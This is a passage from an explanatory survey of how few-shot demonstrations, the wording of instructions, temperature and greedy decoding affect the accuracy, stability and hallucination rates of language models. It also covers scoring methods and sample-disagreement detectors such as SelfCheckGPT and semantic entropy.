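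*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports a related dip in a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose performance falls sharply with the first few demonstrations and then partly recovers as more are added. Someone who compared only zero and two demonstrations might wrongly conclude that demonstrations never help this model. Across five models, the paper identifies four different patterns of performance as demonstrations are added.

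Tang and colleagues studied the upper end, with up to 160 demonstrations. Seven models had to decide whether a software requirement was functional (what the program must do) or non-functional (how fast or secure it must be, for example). The measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

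Precision is the share of items given a label that should have it, and recall is the share of items that should have the label that were given it. The researchers chose demonstrations at random, by similarity of meaning, or by TF-IDF, which matches shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. TF-IDF worked best for six of the seven models.

On the larger of the two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B did best with roughly 5 to 20 demonstrations and slowly declined as more were added. Tang and colleagues call this decline over-prompting. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off instead, and Mistral-7B kept improving. Llama-3.2-3B got worse from the start, and with more than 20 demonstrations it either labelled everything functional or labelled at random.

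Part of the decline may occur because adding demonstrations lowers their average relevance, not just because there are more of them. TF-IDF picks the closest matches first, so the 100th demonstration resembles the new item less than the fifth does. The paper also cites earlier work in which models with long context windows kept improving with hundreds of demonstrations on tasks with very many labels. A model has more to learn from demonstrations in such tasks than in a choice between two labels.

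With a small number of well-chosen demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B reached an F1 score of 95% at its best setting, compared with 94% for the best earlier model fine-tuned for the task.

### Format and wording

The layout around the demonstrations also affects performance. Zhao and colleagues wrote 14 more formats for the film-review task, including dialogues, questions and imitation web pages. Some formats were better than others on average, but GPT-3 remained sensitive to the choice of demonstrations with all of them. Sclar and colleagues later built FormatSpread, a tool that estimates how much a model's performance varies across formats, without access to the model's weights.

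Very small edits can matter in more recent models too. In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) give an example in which adding a single word, an article, to one label's definition changed GPT-3.5's answer. The example uses a software library that writes the prompt from the programmer's code, so the programmer might never see the sentence that caused the change.

The style of an instruction can change a model's score even with greedy decoding. *RCScore* (Jang, Ahn and Shin, 2025) tested ten open models on the same mathematics and science problems, with the instruction written as a command ("Solve the problem step by step"), a question ("Could you solve the problem step by step"), a statement or an exclamation. With greedy decoding, the best and worst styles were 6.7 points apart on AIME for both Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

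The gaps were larger at a temperature of 1, where Jang and colleagues used beam search, a method that follows several candidate texts at once. Qwen2.5-72B's gap reached 16.7 points. Some of that may be random variation between runs rather than sensitivity to wording. The test also had only 30 problems, so the gaps amount to two problems under greedy decoding and five at the higher temperature, and their exact sizes are unreliable.

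Outputs across the four styles were also more similar with greedy decoding. On a scale where 1 means the same grammar, vocabulary and organization, Llama-3.3-70B's answers to GSM8K problems scored 0.67 with greedy decoding and 0.44 without it. Jang and colleagues found that this similarity correlated with accuracy (0.73 under greedy decoding) and suggested using it as a sign of reliability. But the correlation does not show that a stable answer to a given question is more likely to be right, because it pools easy and hard tests, and a model is likely to write more uniform and more accurate answers on the easy ones.

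### Reasoning models

Reasoning models may need demonstrations less. In its January 2025 paper on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek reported that few-shot prompting consistently made the model perform worse, and advised users to describe the problem and the output format without demonstrations. Many people have since treated this advice as a rule for reasoning models in general.

The GPT-5 experiment by Cunha and Macedo suggests the opposite. Several demonstrations roughly doubled the share of valid test cases that GPT-5, also a reasoning model, wrote in the specialized language Alloy. The two findings are compatible if demonstrations help mainly with an unfamiliar output format. Most of GPT-5's zero-shot failures were syntax errors, whereas a mathematics problem with a numerical answer requires little knowledge of format. No experiment has tested this explanation by giving one reasoning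 model both kinds of task.

Qiu and colleagues ran the Qwen3.5 models with thinking mode off, so their results do not show whether explicit reasoning would protect a model from misleading demonstrations.

### When demonstrations help accuracy, stability or both

Since accuracy can hide changes in individual answers, Errica and colleagues propose two other measures. Both start by rewording the task description $Q$ times and averaging the model's answers for each item $x$:

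$$p_\tau(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Q} \sum_{i=1}^{Q} p(y \mid x, \rho_i)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the $i$-th wording. Sensitivity is the entropy of this average, divided by its largest possible value for $K$ labels:

$$S_\tau(x) = -\frac{1}{\ln K} \sum_y p_\tau(y \mid x) \ln p_\tau(y \mid x)$$

It is 0 if the wording never changes the answer and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over all the labels. It needs no correct labels. The consistency measure does, because it compares two items $x$ and $x'$ that share the same correct label $y$:

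$$C_y(x, x') = 1 - \frac{1}{2} \sum_c \left| p_\tau(c \mid x) - p_\tau(c \mid x') \right|$$

Suppose the owner tries 30 wordings on two reviews that are both "mixed". The model labels one of them "mixed" 24 times and "negative" 6 times, for a sensitivity of 0.46. It labels the other "mixed" 9 times and "negative" 21 times, for a sensitivity of 0.56. The consistency of the pair is 0.5, because half the probability would have to move from one label to the other to make the two distributions equal. A model that called every review "negative" would get perfect scores of 0 on sensitivity and 1 on consistency, so neither measure can replace accuracy.

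Errica and colleagues compared a plain instruction with the same instruction plus one demonstration per label, using 30 wordings at a temperature of zero. The table shows average sensitivity and F1 scores for Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. In TREC, the model classifies questions by the type of answer they call for. In CB and RTE, it judges whether one statement follows from another. In DBPedia, it picks one of 14 topics, and in WoS, it identifies the research field of a scientific text.

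| Task and model | Sensitivity, zero-shot | Sensitivity, with demonstrations | F1, zero-shot | F1, with demonstrations | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, Llama | 0.157 | 0.048 | 56.9% | 81.8% | both |
| RTE, Mixtral | 0.195 | 0.046 | 81.4% | 84.7% | both |
| CB, Llama | 0.018 | 0.014 | 92.0% | 93.6% | both |
| TREC, Mixtral | 0.223 | 0.166 | 73.6% | 74.4% | both |
| TREC, Llama | 0.127 | 0.095 | 84.8% | 84.6% | stability only |
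| CB, Mixtral | 0.203 | 0.017 | 67.2% | 65.2% | stability only |
| WoS, Llama | 0.043 | 0.030 | 62.7% | 58.0% | stability only |
| DBPedia, Mixtral | 0.053 | 0.069 | 80.4% | 81.9% | F1 only |
| DBPedia, Llama | 0.018 | 0.030 | 94.8% | 82.7% | neither |
| WoS, Mixtral | 0.112 | 0.142 | 60.6% | 56.6% | neither |

Demonstrations made the answers less sensitive to wording in seven of the ten cases but raised the F1 score in only five. Both measures improved most clearly on RTE, where both models had been sensitive to wording with the plain instruction and Llama had scored not far above guessing. Demonstrations can clarify what such an instruction leaves unspecified, including the form of the answer, which matters because Errica and colleagues count an invalid answer as an error. Llama already did very well on DBPedia without demonstrations, and adding them lowered its score by 12 points.

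On CB, demonstrations made Mixtral's answers almost independent of the prompt's wording, but its F1 score fell slightly, which means that many of its errors became consistent across wordings. Atil and colleagues measured agreement between runs rather than between wordings, and found that demonstrations on average raised accuracy but left agreement almost unchanged.

Each row of the table is based on a single set of demonstrations. The choice and order of demonstrations matter a lot, so another set could move some rows, particularly those with small differences, into a different group.

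A written rule can sometimes replace a demonstration. Errica and colleagues listed the ten TREC questions on which Llama was most sensitive. Nearly all of them asked for a date, such as "When was the telephone invented?" The correct label was "Number", which is not obvious from the name. To the plain instruction, they added one sentence stating that questions about dates belong to that label. Across the 30 wordings, the share of correct answers to these ten questions rose from 51% to 86%.

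## Experiments that measure hallucination

A labelling score is based only on wrong labels, not on anything else the model writes. To measure hallucination, researchers have to decide what counts as one statement, what to check it against, and how to treat "I don't know".

### How researchers score hallucination

Short factual questions are the easiest to grade. SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI released in 2024, sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. These categories can be used to compare a model's answers to the same questions under two prompts, only one of which invites it to abstain.

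| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, wrong, not attempted | 60, 40, 0 | 50, 10, 40 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 40% | 10% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of attempted questions | 40% | 17% |
| Points, with one deducted per error | 20 | 40 |

Prompt A has the higher accuracy but gives four times as many false answers. Grading answers only as right or wrong would still rank it higher, and this kind of grading is one reason models keep guessing.

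A long text can be partly true, so a single grade loses information. FActScore, a method from 2023, splits the text into small claims and reports the share that a reference such as Wikipedia supports. A model can raise that share by writing fewer and safer claims, so interpreting the score also requires knowing the length of the text.

Other tests check whether a supplied document supports each claim, regardless of whether the claim is true. For example, if a restaurant owner asks a model for a menu paragraph about Naples and supplies a leaflet that wrongly calls the city Italy's capital, these tests would count that claim as supported if the model repeated it.

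| Claim | In the leaflet | True |
|---|---|---|
| Naples lies on the coast. | yes | yes |
| Vesuvius stands near the city. | yes | yes |
| Naples is the capital of Italy. | yes | no |
| Vesuvius destroyed Pompeii in AD 79. | no | yes |
| Naples is known for pizza. | no | yes |

The paragraph has a hallucination rate of 40% when checked against the leaflet and 20% when checked against an encyclopaedia. The two methods flag no claims in common.

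Two scores can also diverge when both use the same documents. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) generated documents from a database, so the right answer to every question was known in advance. Some questions had an answer in one document. Others were traps that asked about people or things that appeared in none of the documents, or about details that a document left out. Any specific answer to a question about a nonexistent person was a fabrication.

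Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air had similar accuracy on the ordinary single-document questions, at 90.0% and 91.1%. On the trap questions, which ask for facts that are absent, Llama fabricated an answer 53.0% of the time and GLM 5.8%. The ability to find facts is separate from the ability to avoid inventing missing ones, and a test without trap questions measures only the first.

### Greedy decoding in 2022

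An early comparison of decoding methods found a large advantage for greedy decoding. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, gave a sentence to models with between 126 million and 530 billion weights and let them continue it. They compared greedy decoding with top-p sampling at $p = 0.9$ and checked the continuations against Wikipedia in two ways:

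$$\text{entity error} = \frac{\text{names absent from the Wikipedia article}}{\text{all names in the output}}, \qquad \text{entailment} = \frac{\text{outputs that Wikipedia implies}}{\text{all outputs}}$$

"Names" here covers people, places, dates and similar items that a program can detect. The first measure would miss the false claim about Naples, because an article on Naples contains both "Naples" and "Italy". The second is stricter, because it counts an output against the model if Wikipedia neither confirms nor contradicts it. On 200 continuations, the two measures correlated well with one author's fact-checking (0.81 for entailment and −0.77 for entity error). Adding two crowd workers' judgements and taking a majority vote reduced the correlations to about half that size.

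The table gives results for prompts that were themselves true. Repetition measures repeated phrases at the end of the text.

| Weights | Entity error, top-p | Entity error, greedy | Entailment, top-p | Entailment, greedy | Repetition, top-p | Repetition, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 63.7% | 48.6% | 0.9% | 8.4% | 0.6% | 59.1% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.4% | 39.9% | 2.9% | 12.9% | 0.2% | 33.1% |
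| 8.3 billion | 40.6% | 28.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 0.1% | 19.4% |
| 530 billion | 33.3% | 20.9% | 11.8% | 31.9% | 0.1% | 15.9% |

Switching to greedy decoding, with nothing else changed, cut entity errors by 12 to 15 points at every model size, but it also made the models repeat themselves. Given a true sentence about lung cancer, the largest model wrote a sentence estimating annual diagnoses, then repeated it over and over. Repetitive text contains fewer separate facts that could be wrong, which may explain some of the improvement.

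Greedy decoding rules out random sampling as a cause of error, and the errors that remained under it were mostly wrong associations. For example, the largest model attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman, who writes similar books, rather than to Nicholas Sparks.

Lee and colleagues suspected that randomness does most harm late in a sentence. "The film is based on a novel by" can still end truthfully, but only one name will make it true. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore shrinks the pool of candidate tokens as the sentence proceeds:

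$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\ p \times \lambda^{t-1}\}$$

Here $t$ is the token's position in the sentence, $\lambda$ sets how fast the pool shrinks, and $\omega$ is the lowest share of probability it can cover. With $p = \lambda = 0.9$ and $\omega = 0.3$, the pool covers 90% of the probability at the first token, 59% at the fifth and 30% from the twelfth onward. It returns to 90% at the start of each sentence. With these values, the 1.3-billion-weight model had an entity error of 42.1%, close to the greedy result, and its repetition fell from 33.1% to 7.1%.

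*The Dawn After the Dark* (2024) later compared factual-nucleus sampling across five subject areas with another compromise, which decodes greedily only when the model is confident. Factual-nucleus sampling did well in science, education and open-domain questions, and the other method did well in biomedicine and science, but neither was best in all five areas.

The models of 2022 had been trained only to predict text, and they were generating open-ended text. People now mostly use models trained to follow instructions, often with a document in the prompt, and greedy decoding has a much smaller advantage in that setting.

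### Temperature tests from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent test, by Roig, covered 35 open models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, with eight runs at each. Each prompt contained 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens of documents. Across 90 combinations of model, document length and processor type, temperature zero had the best overall accuracy in 54 but the lowest fabrication rate in only 42. A higher temperature had the lowest fabrication rate in the other 48.

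The count does not support Roig's conclusion that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models. Three of the four settings are above zero, so if temperature had no effect, one of those three would produce the fewest fabrications about 75% of the time by chance. This happened 53% of the time. The result fits a mixture in which fabrication rises with temperature for some models and falls for others, and it gives no reason to expect that raising the temperature of a randomly chosen model would reduce fabrication.

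The differences were also small, with a median gap of about 2 points in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature at the shortest length. Qwen3 235B at temperature zero had fabrication rates of 24.0% and 21.6% on two servers with identical processors, so ordinary variation can produce a gap of that size. The choice of model mattered far more. At the shortest length, the models' lowest fabrication rates at any temperature ranged from 1.2% to 78.3%. Document length also mattered. GLM 4.6 fabricated answers to 7.0% of the trap questions at 32,000 tokens and 69.5% at 200,000.

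Temperature zero had a clearer drawback with long documents. Some models got stuck in loops until they hit the length limit, up to 48 times as often at temperature zero as at 1.0. Such loops were rare at 32,000 tokens. They resemble the repetition that Lee and colleagues measured, and Google warns of the same kind of failure in Gemini 3 at low temperatures.

A smaller test from September 2026 found almost no effect of temperature on accuracy. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) asked questions about 100 Wikipedia excerpts and about versions of those excerpts with invented names, dates and numbers. The prompts contained no demonstrations. For a third of the questions, the excerpt did not contain the answer, so the correct response was "Cannot be determined".

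| Model | Excerpts | Accuracy at 0 | Accuracy at 0.5 | Accuracy at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | original | 69.7% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | invented details | 66.5% | 66.0% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | original | 91.7% | 91.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | invented details | 88.8% | 88.7% | 88.1% |

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1.0 lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.2 points, while replacing familiar details with invented ones lowered it by about 3 points at every temperature. Accuracy counts failed arithmetic and needless abstentions as errors along with invented answers, so these figures could hide a change in hallucination. Tighidet and colleagues also checked whether unsupported answers came from facts recalled from training. When the nine models in their main experiment got a reasoning question about an altered excerpt wrong, they gave the answer from the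 original article in only 1.0 to 3.2% of cases, so most of these errors were not recalled facts.

*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) reports a much stronger effect. Over ten runs per setting, accuracy on factual questions fell as temperature rose for every model and dataset. Small Llama models lost over 60% of their accuracy in some cases, while GPT-4o-mini and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost less.

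Both results are possible because sampling reduces accuracy only slightly when the correct answer has a probability near 1, and much more when that answer ranks first with a low probability. Supplying a document that contains the answer may raise the answer's probability to near 1 on most questions. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), which also tested answers based on a supplied text, most models' scores stayed within 0.01 to 0.02 across temperatures from 0 to 1. The exception was Falcon-7B, an older model, whose score on one dataset fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

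Output with a higher hallucination score is not always less useful. *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025), a study of drug discovery, used Llama-3.1-8B to describe molecules at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, then gave the descriptions to a model that predicted the molecules' properties. The descriptions became less factual as the temperature rose, but the accuracy of the predictions varied by less than 3%.

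Small tests can give conflicting results about the effect of temperature. In *Grounded Optimization* (2026), GPT-4.1-nano rewrote personal documents at four temperatures. A detector found an average of 2.48 hallucinations per document at temperature zero and 1.80 at 1.0. With a set of safeguards switched on, the averages were 0.12 and 0.24. The counts imply about 25 documents per setting, so the averages with safeguards represent totals of three and six hallucinations. Without the safeguards, the standard deviation exceeded the average at every temperature, and the paper rightly treats the apparent trend with caution.

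### An invented detail in the prompt

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable to adversarial hallucination attacks during clinical decision support*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test or a disease that does not exist. Six models received every case under default settings, at temperature zero, and with an added instruction meant to reduce hallucination. An answer counted as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail.

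The added instruction lowered the average hallucination rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero did not significantly improve the results. Each condition changed only one thing from the default, so the experiment compares the two remedies fairly.

The result makes sense if the models' most probable response was already to accept the invented detail. Greedy decoding would keep that response, while an instruction could change it. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on industrial uses, similarly argues that a lower temperature reduces variation between runs but cannot prevent errors caused by missing, outdated or wrong associations in the model's weights.

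The study used its own, unusual definition of hallucination. The false detail came from the user, so a checker who compared the answer with the prompt would find support for it. The prompts were also designed to mislead, so the rates do not measure how often models hallucinate about ordinary patients.

### Demonstrations that abstain, leak or mislead

If an instruction can make a model more cautious, a demonstration might too. A prompt could include an unanswerable question followed by "I don't know". On the Bayesian account by Xie and colleagues, this demonstration would be evidence that the task allows abstention, while a prompt with only definite answers would be evidence that it does not.

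*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) mixed answerable questions with ones that have no definite answer. It found that demonstrations helped models recognize the second group, although the models remained well behind people. The baseline prompts had no demonstrations, so the gain could come from a clearer format as well as from the example of abstaining. A stricter test would keep the demonstrated questions fixed and change one answer from a guess to "I don't know".

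For the same reason, demonstrations that all give an answer could plausibly have the opposite effect and encourage guessing. GPT-3's majority-label bias also suggests this, since "I don't know" never appears as an answer in such a prompt. But that bias was measured on ordinary labels and could be much larger or smaller for abstentions.

There is more direct evidence that models copy content from demonstrations. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues saw this in GPT-3's factual answers, and Yan and colleagues saw it in solutions to mathematics problems. A wrongly copied fact is a hallucination that can be traced to the prompt. In the restaurant owner's case, the model might copy a mention of soup from the first demonstration into its reason for labeling a review that never mentions soup.

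False statements in the prompt can similarly lead to more false statements in the output. When Lee and colleagues used false opening sentences instead of true ones, the largest model's entity error under greedy decoding rose from 20.9% to 28.0%. After the sentence "Cancer can be prevented by drinking too much alcohol", greedy decoding produced the same claim about eating too much red meat, then sugar, then fat. The gap in error between true and false openings was wider for the largest model than for the smallest, perhaps because larger models imitate the prompt better. But the true and false openings were about different facts, so differences in topic may explain some of the gap.

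In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models classification tasks with either correct or incorrect labels in the demonstrations. A language model processes text in a sequence of layers, and the researchers read off the answer the model would have given after each one. In the early layers, correct and incorrect demonstrations led to similar answers. After a certain layer the answers diverged, and accuracy with the incorrect demonstrations fell steadily.

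A few attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, accounted for part of the decline. These heads were in the late layers and copied wrong labels from the demonstrations. Switching them off reduced the damage. The model had therefore computed a better answer partway through than the one it finally gave. Greedy decoding cannot recover that answer because it uses only the final scores. The experiment measured wrong labels rather than false statements, so it supports a mechanism for copying errors but does not give a hallucination rate.

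### Why a model can follow a rule but depart from the evidence

A model may answer in exactly the format the prompt asks for, yet give a year that contradicts the document in that prompt. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated this contrast in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*. They used greedy decoding for free-form generation.

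They built pairs of prompts that differed only in the rule or only in the evidence. One document might give the year 2024 and its twin 2029. For any answer $y$, they computed

$$\Phi(y) = \log p(y \mid C, x) - \log p(y \mid \tilde{C}, x)$$

where $x$ is the question, $C$ the original context and $\tilde{C}$ the altered one. A positive value means that the original context makes the answer more probable.

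A positive value does not mean that the model gives that answer. Suppose the original document raises the probability of "2024" from 10% to 30%, so that $\Phi$ is $\ln 3$, or 1.10. If the model still gives "2021" a probability of 60% because of its training, greedy decoding returns "2021". The evidence tripled the probability of the correct year and still lost. The researchers measure the shortfall with a margin,

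$$m = \log p(y^*) - \max_{v \neq y^*} \log p(v)$$

where $y^*$ is the token that the rule or evidence calls for. In the example, $m$ is $\ln(0.3/0.6)$, or −0.69. Greedy decoding picks the right token only when the margin is positive.

To test whether the rule or evidence causes the choice, Chen and colleagues isolated its direct contribution. At each layer, attention updates the token being processed with a weighted sum of information from earlier tokens. The part that comes from the rule or the evidence is

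$$B = \sum_a \sum_{s \in S} \alpha^{(a)}_s\, V^{(a)}_s\, W^{(a)}$$

where $S$ is the set of tokens in that part of the prompt, $a$ runs over the attention heads, $\alpha$ is the weight a head gives to token $s$, $V$ is the information taken from it, and $W$ converts the result into the form that the rest of the model uses. The researchers then deleted this part of the sum while the model was writing. The ranges below cover the three models.

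| What the answer should contain | Contribution intact | Contribution removed |
|---|---|---|
| The format set by the rule | 100% | 2–5% |
| The fact in the evidence, where the model had stated it correctly | 100% | 10–17% |
| The fact in the evidence, at points where an earlier text had hallucinated | 62% | 8–14% |

For the last row, the researchers took hallucinations that people had marked in RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts, and had the three models continue each text from just before the error. Even in these cases, the evidence strongly affected which fact the models chose.

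Chen and colleagues' proposed explanation is that rules and evidence need to determine the output at different points. A formatting rule affects many structural choices throughout the answer, while evidence matters at a few tokens, such as the digits of a year. If the evidence has too little influence at those tokens, the model states something false even though the surrounding text follows the rule.

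Strengthening the evidence's contribution at the failed tokens reversed some of the errors. At four times the normal addition, the models stated the supported fact in 57.5% of the RAGTruth cases, up from 28.8% with no addition. With a random signal of the same size, the share was 25.0%. Failed rule choices were much harder to reverse. Their median margin was −14.6, compared with −3.0 for failures on the researchers' own evidence tasks. Even at sixteen times the normal addition, the models did not choose the required token.

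A simple formula estimates how much strengthening a failed choice needs:

$$\hat{\beta} = -\frac{m}{S}$$

Here $S$ is how much the margin improves per unit of added contribution. For example, a margin of −3 and a gain of 1.5 per unit give $\hat{\beta} = 2$. The predictions agreed with the outcome in 79% of cases. The formula is an approximation that works near the model's original state, and users of a hosted model cannot adjust these contributions.

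In a further test, the prompt included two sources with conflicting facts and labelled one as primary, meaning more trustworthy. The models preferred the primary source's fact in only 28 to 35% of cases. Weakening the primary source made its fact less probable, so the source still had some influence.

Chen and colleagues also applied the method to demonstrations. They used film reviews and questions sorted by type, and changed which label stood for which class, so the models could learn the rule only from how texts and labels were paired. On the film reviews, the models followed the demonstrated pairing 79 to 85% of the time. When the researchers kept the same texts and labels but broke the pairing, the figure fell to between 42 and 54%, about chance level. Min and colleagues had found that random labels lowered performance only slightly, but the models in their tests could rely on the labels'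 usual meanings.

Nearly all of the demonstrations' direct effect came from the label tokens. Restoring only the labels' contribution recovered 91 to 99% of the effect, while restoring only the texts' contribution recovered 2 to 11%. A demonstration that abstains would have "I don't know" in place of the label, so it could have a strong influence, but the experiment included only ordinary classes.

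The analysis identifies where another answer overrides the evidence, but not why training left that answer so strong. The rule tasks and the evidence tasks came from different collections, so differences between the tasks themselves may account for part of the contrast in results. The analysis covered only three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, a narrow basis for conclusions about the much larger models that most people use.

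### Fewer hallucinations or more repeatable ones

Changing the temperature can change which answers are false without changing the hallucination rate. Suppose a model answers the same 100 factual questions ten times. With sampling, each question has a 10% chance of a false answer in every run, while with greedy decoding the same 10 questions get the same false answers every time. The hallucination rate averages 10% in both cases.

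| | Sampling | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| False answers per run | 10 on average | 10 |
| Questions with a false answer in at least one run | about 65 | 10 |
| Questions with a false answer in every run | almost none | 10 |

Both settings have a hallucination rate of 10%. Someone who checks every greedy answer once can correct the ten errors and reuse the corrected answers. Someone who checks nothing is worse off with greedy decoding, since rerunning the questions would reveal no disagreement between answers. Methods that detect hallucination by comparing samples depend on the variation that greedy decoding removes.

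A study needs to report both the hallucination rate and the agreement between outputs to show whether a setting made errors rarer and whether it made them more repeatable. How much can be learned about one setting from the rate also depends on what else changed.

| Comparison | What the researchers changed | What else could affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, greedy decoding and top-p | decoding | greedy texts repeat themselves and so contain fewer facts |
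| Roig, four temperatures | temperature | ordinary variation between runs is about as large as many of the gaps |
| Tighidet and colleagues, three temperatures | temperature | one run at zero, three at each higher setting |
| Omar and colleagues, temperature zero and default | temperature | the default differs between models |
| Omar and colleagues, with and without the instruction | instruction | a longer prompt |
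| Yin and colleagues, with and without demonstrations | demonstrations | format, prompt length and permission to abstain all change together |
| Halawi and colleagues, correct and incorrect labels | labels in the demonstrations | the task measures classification, not factual claims |
| Chen and colleagues, paired contexts | the rule or the evidence | different tasks for rules and for evidence |

None of these comparisons varies both the demonstrations and the temperature. A model given four demonstrations at temperature zero could therefore hallucinate more or less than the separate results suggest. Testing this would require running the same questions with and without demonstrations, each under both greedy decoding and sampling, and counting false answers, abstentions and agreement between runs separately.

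## Using disagreement between samples to detect hallucination

A model that has learned a person's birthday usually gives most of its probability to one date, so ten random samples will tend to agree. If it hasn't learned the birthday, it may spread the probability over many dates, and the samples will then tend to differ. Several hallucination detectors therefore treat disagreement between samples as a warning.

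Greedy decoding hides disagreement between samples, because it returns a single date in both cases and normally returns the same date on every repeat. Rounding causes some variation, but this is a poor substitute because it appears only where two tokens are almost tied. Someone who wants a greedy answer can still use these detectors by drawing extra samples at a higher temperature. The detectors can also be used with a service that fixes the temperature at 1.0, because its answers already vary.

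### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales described one such detector in *SelfCheckGPT* (2023). It needs only the model's text, with no access to token probabilities and no database of facts. The user first generates a main answer with greedy decoding, then draws 20 more answers to the same prompt at a temperature of 1. A second program compares each sentence of the main answer with each sample and estimates the probability that the sample contradicts it. The average is the sentence's score:

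$$S(r_i) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} P(\text{contradiction} \mid r_i, s_n)$$

where $r_i$ is the $i$-th sentence, $s_n$ is the $n$-th sample and $N$ is the number of samples.

Suppose the restaurant owner asks for a menu note about a little-known cheese. The main answer states in its first sentence that the cheese comes from sheep's milk, and in its second that a monk first made it in 1612. Five samples all mention sheep's milk, but most give other dates. If the contradiction probabilities for the second sentence are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, its score is their average, 0.7, while the first sentence scores close to 0. The owner can keep the first sentence and check the claim about the monk.

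The method has five versions, which compare a sentence with a sample using word overlap, similarity of meaning, question answering, a check for contradiction, or a language model's judgment of whether the sample supports the sentence. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) used the contradiction version as its baseline because it had outperformed the first three.

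The original test of SelfCheckGPT used passages that GPT-3 wrote about people with Wikipedia biographies. About 73% of the sentences contained an error, so a detector that flagged sentences at random would have scored 73 for area under the precision-recall curve. A detector based on GPT-3's average token probability scored 83, and the best version of SelfCheckGPT scored 93. Few current models make errors this often, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

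### Semantic entropy

Free-text answers can differ in wording without differing in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore grouped the samples by meaning before measuring disagreement. They drew ten answers per question at a temperature of 1 and put two answers in the same group if a language model judged that each implied the other in the context of the question. They then computed the entropy over the groups. The standard version estimates the probability of a meaning from the probabilities of the sampled texts. A discrete version, for services that return only text, uses the share of samples in each group, and it performed about as well.

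Suppose someone asks a model when the bridge in a small town opened. Six of the ten answers mean 1931, three mean 1913 and one means 1958. The semantic entropy in bits is

$$-(0.6 \log_2 0.6 + 0.3 \log_2 0.3 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1) = 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33 = 1.30$$

after rounding.

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All mean 1931 | 0 bits |
| Six mean 1931, three 1913, one 1958 | 1.30 bits |
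| Ten different years | 3.32 bits |

If ten answers all meant 1931 but each was worded differently, the entropy of the raw text would be 3.32 bits and would falsely indicate hallucination, while the semantic entropy would be zero.

Grouping can go wrong too. In one of the paper's examples, some samples dated the launch of a television service to 1 October 1998 and others just to 1998. The full date implies the year but not the other way round, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

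A paragraph contains many claims, and two samples may differ only because they cover different ones. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split the paragraph into claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. For each question, they sampled three new answers, added the original claim, and computed the entropy of the set. They then averaged the entropies across each claim's questions. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this method detected errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

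The main test covered five sets of questions and six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. The researchers withheld the passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few errors to study when given them. The result therefore applies to facts recalled from training, not to answers based on a supplied document.

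A high score also does not show why the model is uncertain. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes that semantic entropy cannot distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one that failed to use it.

### Falsehoods that every sample repeats

If the model gives the same wrong year in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is zero and SelfCheckGPT finds no contradiction. Farquhar and colleagues don't aim to detect such cases, only what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. A common misconception learned from the training data doesn't change in this way.

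Estimates of how often models repeat a falsehood vary widely. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and found that all ten samples were identical for about 12% of hallucinations. That share would be at least as high if it included samples with the same meaning but different words. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that over 68% of one group of errors by instruction-trained models persisted across ten samples. Neither figure is a general rate, because the first is a share of all hallucinations in a single test and the second covers only a selected group of errors.

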